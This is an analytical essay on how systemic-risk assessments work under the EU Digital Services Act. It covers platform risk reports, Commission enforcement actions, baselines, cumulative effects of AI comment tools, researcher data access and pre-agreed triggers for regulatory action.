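Companies published a second round of DSA risk reports in November 2025. Two European advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, examined what five companies had written about civic discourse and elections. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) rates the reports on a five-point scale from very weak to very strong:

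| Company | Analysis of its own design | Range of risks to civic discourse | Evidence that measures work | Openness about staff and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

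Companies mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign governments and operators of fake account networks. They acknowledged that ranking could influence risks but rarely examined it as a cause. TikTok described how fast its recommender can amplify a video but disclosed no negative findings or empirical study. LinkedIn considered whether its design might make harm worse and largely concluded that its professional character protected it. The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, even though politics on Instagram relies much more on influencers.

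The ratings are the judgement of two groups that campaign on these subjects, and another reader might have been more generous. The groups also found that none of the companies gave baseline figures, a counterfactual or a measurable outcome for the steps it had taken, which is easier to check and more damaging. If a company says it now recommends a smaller amount of divisive material, outsiders can't tell whether the reduction was 2 per cent or 60, or whether it would have happened anyway.

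Companies could fairly answer that regulators never told them what a good report looks like. The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, to publish a yearly report on systemic risks that includes best practices. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the first report stressed that these risks concern design and large-scale effects, not single pieces of content. Liberties and EPD read the same report as focusing mostly on bad actors. The first report set no standard for judging the companies, and the second didn't single out any practice as good or best, according to datalawgy's newsletter *DSA tracker #10*.

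The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) gave companies official guidance on one subject, reducing risks to elections. This may help explain why the companies wrote so much about elections and so little about how people argue between elections.

### Why assessments turn into paperwork

Liberties and EPD warn that reporting could become a "compliance ritual". An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University suggests why, drawing on research into how firms respond to regulation. Firms fit new duties into their existing teams and routines, and those routines can filter out the information about risk that the regulator wanted. For example, a platform with a large department for removing fake accounts will probably write a thorough chapter on them.

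Firms can also leave information they already have out of their assessments. In a preliminary finding on the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, the Commission said that Meta had disregarded available information about how long minors use the apps at night. Meta disputes the findings. If the Commission is right, Meta already had the data but didn't treat it as evidence of a risk, so better research wouldn't have improved the assessment.

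The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the companies choose which outcomes to measure. Liberties and EPD want the Commission to develop core indicators. For news feeds, these could include the share of hostile posts near the top under the current ranking and under a chronological one, and the difference in hostility between ordinary users and a long-term holdout group. Every company would have to report them, including those that expect poor results.

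A fixed list of indicators may lead companies to work only on what is on it, much as bias testers came to rely on one convenient measure. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping a few indicators constant, so that people can follow them over time, and asking independent researchers to choose an extra one that changes each year.

### What regulators have punished

inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report of 3 December 2026, counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach under the DSA and fines for three companies: €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for Temu and €120 million for X. None of the fines was for damaging public debate. AliExpress and Temu, both online marketplaces, had failed to deal properly with the risk of illegal products. X's fine was for poor transparency. Its offences included a misleading blue tick and an advertising archive that researchers couldn't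 use reliably, as Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains.

The AliExpress case could still matter for structural harm. The Commission faulted the company for not properly assessing how its recommender spread illegal products, and for having no quantitative metrics in its assessment. The same criticism would apply to a platform that wrote several pages about polarisation without measuring it. The regulator would only have to prove that the company failed to assess the risk diligently, not that its feed divided a country, which would be almost impossible to prove.

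The drawback is that a company might be able to cure such a breach by writing a better report. The Commission seems to have guarded against this in Temu's case. On 26 October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to fix the breach and gave the company four months to carry it out, with an independent audit. According to Fakti.bg's *EC*, the Commission will then decide whether the measures actually limit the risk to consumers.

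The European Commission came closer to addressing structural harm on 6 November 2026, when its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's main feed. If somebody keeps watching videos about sadness or weight loss, the system treats this as interest and shows them more. Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026) ("The European Commission accuses TikTok of harming mental health with its For You feed") reports that pressing "Not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of what users say they want. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. TikTok says the Commission's statements are fundamentally inaccurate.

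The regulator's complaint here is about a recommender that works as designed. But the finding concerns mental health, which researchers can study in individual users. An equivalent finding on polarisation would need evidence about people who never open the app.

Cases about politics have moved slowly. The Commission began investigating how X manages the risks of its recommender in December 2023, and datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7* reports that it later extended the investigation. *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* (2026), a Romanian press summary, describes a possible penalty over interference in Romania's 2024 election, but that case mainly concerns abuse of the platform. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and finds a "sobering picture" of the law's effectiveness.

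When people complain about delays, the Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. That is reasonable for any single case. But when a harm accumulates over years, a slow investigation is itself a problem, because political parties and newspapers adapt to the ranking in the meantime.

### Recording a baseline before launch

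Impact assessments are better when they start before a product is released. The DSA already requires companies to assess some new features before launch, which would be the natural time to record conditions without those features.

The tool that helps residents comment on draft rules, and could overwhelm a public agency with comments, shows how much this matters. Suppose that similar proposals attracted an average of 2,000 comments before the tool's release, with a standard deviation of 600, and that researchers will compare them with 12 proposals after it. With records of 24 earlier proposals, and the usual significance level and power, they could reliably detect a rise of about 600 comments per proposal. With records of only three, they could reliably detect only a rise of about 1,100 or more. A smaller increase might be real, but researchers couldn't reliably distinguish it from the effect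 of an ordinary run of controversial proposals.

The records have to cover every indicator the assessor plans to use, not only the number of comments. For a news feed, that includes how parties and newspapers write before the ranking changes, because the assessor can't learn this later from a holdout group.

Organisations that adopt AI need a baseline too. The British toolkit, which officials wrote for a government AI assistant called Assist, describes an imaginary employee, Marco, whose employer automates all his easy tasks. He enjoys the change at first, but without routine emails to break up the day, he and his colleagues become exhausted and get less done. The toolkit points out that their productivity could have fallen for many other reasons, so the employer may carry on automating. An employer that had measured workload and output beforehand would have a better chance of noticing the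 harm.

### Assessing many systems together

Environmental regulators often face a similar problem. Ten factories may together kill the fish in a river even though each discharges too little to hurt them on its own. A cumulative assessment therefore adds a project's effects to those of everything else on the river. A strategic assessment examines a whole plan, such as one for a new industrial district, before anyone applies to build a factory there.

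The same arithmetic applies to comment tools. The agency's staff read 200 comments a day, or 6,000 in 30 working days. Suppose each of ten competing tools adds 900 comments to the usual 2,000:

- With one tool, the agency receives 2,900 comments and needs 14.5 working days.
- With all ten, it receives 11,000 and needs 55.
- If one company withdraws its tool and its users give up, the agency still receives 10,100 and needs more than 50.

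Every developer could truthfully report that its own tool leaves the agency well within the limit. Six of the ten would have to withdraw before the total fell below 6,000.

A separate report from each company can't reveal this, and the DSA requires each assessment to be specific to the company's own services. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. The Knight Institute essay makes a similar point about Hurricane Katrina. Because a levee had broken, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but this didn't repair the run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure that had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

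Someone who can see the whole market has to add up the effects of individual systems. In Europe, the yearly report from the Board for Digital Services would be a good place to do this, since the Board already collects the risks that recur across platforms. For public comments, a strategic assessment would examine whether an open comment box can still work once most residents have AI that can write their comments for them. A ministry could answer that question before any particular tool becomes popular.

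### Giving researchers data

Outsiders need a company's data to check what it reports. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data through national regulators. It also requires large platforms to let qualified researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks.

Researchers have had trouble getting access to platform data. In *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024), AlgorithmWatch complained that outside researchers had much less information than everyone else involved, which made it hard even to choose what to study. In 2025, the Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have set up burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). X has since promised eligible researchers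 free access and quicker decisions. It will also state in its terms that they may collect public data automatically.

Researchers can use public posts alone to study how parties change their tone, but to find out what a ranking rule does to readers, they also need to know what each person saw, which version of the rule was running and who was in the holdout group. A platform could help most by offering an experiment in which researchers choose which outcomes to measure and the company assigns the feeds.

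Wider access could expose sensitive records of what people read about politics, as well as some methods that a company has a legitimate interest in keeping from competitors. Researchers could often limit this exposure by working inside the company's systems and taking out only totals. But a company that can withhold any result as confidential could hide an unwelcome one, so the regulator should settle disputes about what counts as confidential.

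### Deciding in advance what a finding will trigger

When an assessor finds a problem after launch, the product already has customers and managers have promised results, so people have reasons to explain the problem away. It is easier to agree before launch which findings will lead to which actions.

The agency might set a limit of 30 working days for its backlog, or 6,000 unread comments. But waiting for that number would be a mistake. If 500 comments arrive each day and staff read 200, the backlog grows by 300 a day and reaches the limit in 20 days. If extra readers take 10 days to arrange, the agency has to call them earlier:

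alert level = limit − (daily growth × days needed to respond)

This gives an alert level of 6,000 − (300 × 10) = 3,000 unread comments. If 800 comments arrived each day, the backlog would grow by 600 a day and the alert level would be zero, so the agency would need readers already on call. To keep up with 500 comments a day, it needs 13 readers, each handling 40 comments a day, which is eight more readers than it has.

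Different actions also need different amounts of evidence. Extra readers help whether AI caused the flood or the proposal was simply unpopular, so the agency doesn't have to know the cause. An order that restricts the tool does depend on the cause, and should wait for a comparison with agencies where residents don't have it. Assuming that a ministry acts as regulator, the full plan might look like this:

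| Finding | Who watches | Who must act | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backlog will pass 6,000 before help can arrive | Agency | Agency | Bring in extra readers |
| The backlog has passed 6,000 | Agency | Agency and ministry | Announce the delay, pay for more staff and move the decision date |
| Over a year, proposals attract twice as many comments as at similar agencies without the tools | Independent researchers | Ministry | Require all developers to group comments that make the same points |
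| The agency cites fewer residents who had no professional help than similar agencies do | Independent researchers | Agency | Add another way to take part, such as a vote on short statements |
| None of these happens in two years | Ministry | Ministry | End the extra reporting |

The last row is there because precaution has costs, and money spent on monitoring could pay for another reader. A simple rule is to act when the chance of the harm, multiplied by the loss that the action would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose a missed deadline would cost £200,000. Eight extra readers for 20 days at £150 a day cost £24,000, so hiring them makes sense if the chance of missing the deadline is above 12 per cent. If suspending the tool would prevent the same loss but silence residents whose participation the ministry values at £150,000, the chance would have to exceed 75 per cent. People will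 disagree about that valuation, but stating it allows them to debate it.

Article 36 of the DSA also gives the Commission an emergency power to order platforms to act, initially for up to three months, when "extraordinary circumstances" seriously threaten public security or public health. This might help during a riot, but political hostility that rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation each year will never look extraordinary enough to trigger it.

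### Who decides what counts as harm

Nobody is likely to defend a backlog, but people disagree about what damages public debate. When researchers switched on X's ranked feed in 2023, some users' opinions became more conservative. Readers will disagree about whether that shift was a harm or a correction of years of press bias. A regulator with the power to change a feed because opinion had moved in what it considered the wrong direction would be dangerous under any government.

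Compulsory measures are safer when they are based on outcomes that people would object to without knowing which party benefits, such as threats against candidates or dislike of ordinary voters on the other side. Supporters of rival parties could agree on a list of these outcomes before any results arrive. Shifts in opinion on policy still belong in the published assessment, since voters may want to know about them, but they shouldn't trigger an order. The DSA gives some protection by requiring companies to consider how their countermeasures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

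A fall in hostility could mean that people have become afraid to speak, which an assessor can check by asking users whether they hold back political opinions. Some activists also think hostility towards a particular party is deserved. That is a disagreement about values, and elected representatives are better placed than an assessor to decide how much it should matter.

### Dividing the work

The Knight Institute essay criticises laws that leave assessment mainly to the companies that build and use AI. These companies aren't independent, and they lack some of the expertise needed to judge effects on society. The essay recommends that an organisation using an AI system assess its own use and leave systemic risks to others. That is sensible, since a small town that buys a chatbot can't study the national electorate. Other scholars reply that only the companies have enough staff and technical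 knowledge for the job.

Both arguments are right about different parts of the work. Companies have the data and can run experiments, but they shouldn't choose the outcomes or judge the results. A practical division would follow what each party can see:

| Who | What they can see | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use of the product across all customers, and every change to it | Keep a holdout group, record versions and report total use |
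| Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Effects on its own staff and the people it serves | Record a baseline, test whether staff catch errors and track complaints |
| Regulator | Reports from all the companies | Choose core outcomes, add effects together and order remedies |
| Independent researchers | Whatever data the law opens to them | Design comparisons, repeat the companies' analyses and publish the results |

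This arrangement leaves a gap in cases like the comment tool, where the overloaded agency neither built nor bought the tool. The agency may have the best evidence of harm but no power over the developers, who have no reason to count its unread letters. A law for such cases would need to let affected bodies report an overload and require the regulator to respond.

Research also needs funding without conditions. The DSA charges large platforms a yearly fee for their own supervision, capped at 0.05 per cent of worldwide net income, so a company with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million. A similar levy could fund long field studies, if the companies had no say in who carried them out.

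### When no single firm's change would help

If one news feed stops rewarding attacks and its rivals don't, parties may post their attacks elsewhere. When a significant systemic risk concerns several large platforms, Article 45 of the DSA lets the Commission invite them to draw up a code of conduct with smaller services, public authorities and campaign groups. The code should set measurable targets and provide for regular reports on the results.

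Joining a code is voluntary, but the yearly audit also covers the commitments a company has made under one, which makes them harder to ignore. Enforcement is weak. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the Board may "invite" them to take the necessary action. Rivals who agree on how to design their products must also comply with competition law, and a regulator should make sure that the agreement doesn't keep new companies out.

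A code could commit every large platform to reduce the weight its feed gives to replies, starting in the same month in some countries and six months later in others. No company would lose users to a rival in the same country that had kept the old rule, and researchers could compare the early and late countries, including how political parties and newspapers respond. If hostility didn't fall in the early countries, the platforms could drop the change before it reached the rest.

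A voluntary agreement among developers of comment tools to group similar comments would be fragile, because campaigners would choose a tool whose developer hadn't joined. The ministry could make grouping compulsory for all ten tools. Or the agency could change its own process, for example by inviting a random sample of residents to discuss night flights, in addition to taking open comments. That remedy works for any number of tools and doesn't require persuading any developer.

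Rival governments have no regulator above them to impose a common rule. Suppose each would be safer if neither could photograph the other's missile launchers every two minutes. They could agree on a slower rate, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it, such as shared records of satellite orbits and inspections of ground stations. Without such checks, both would have a reason to keep taking photographs at the faster rate.
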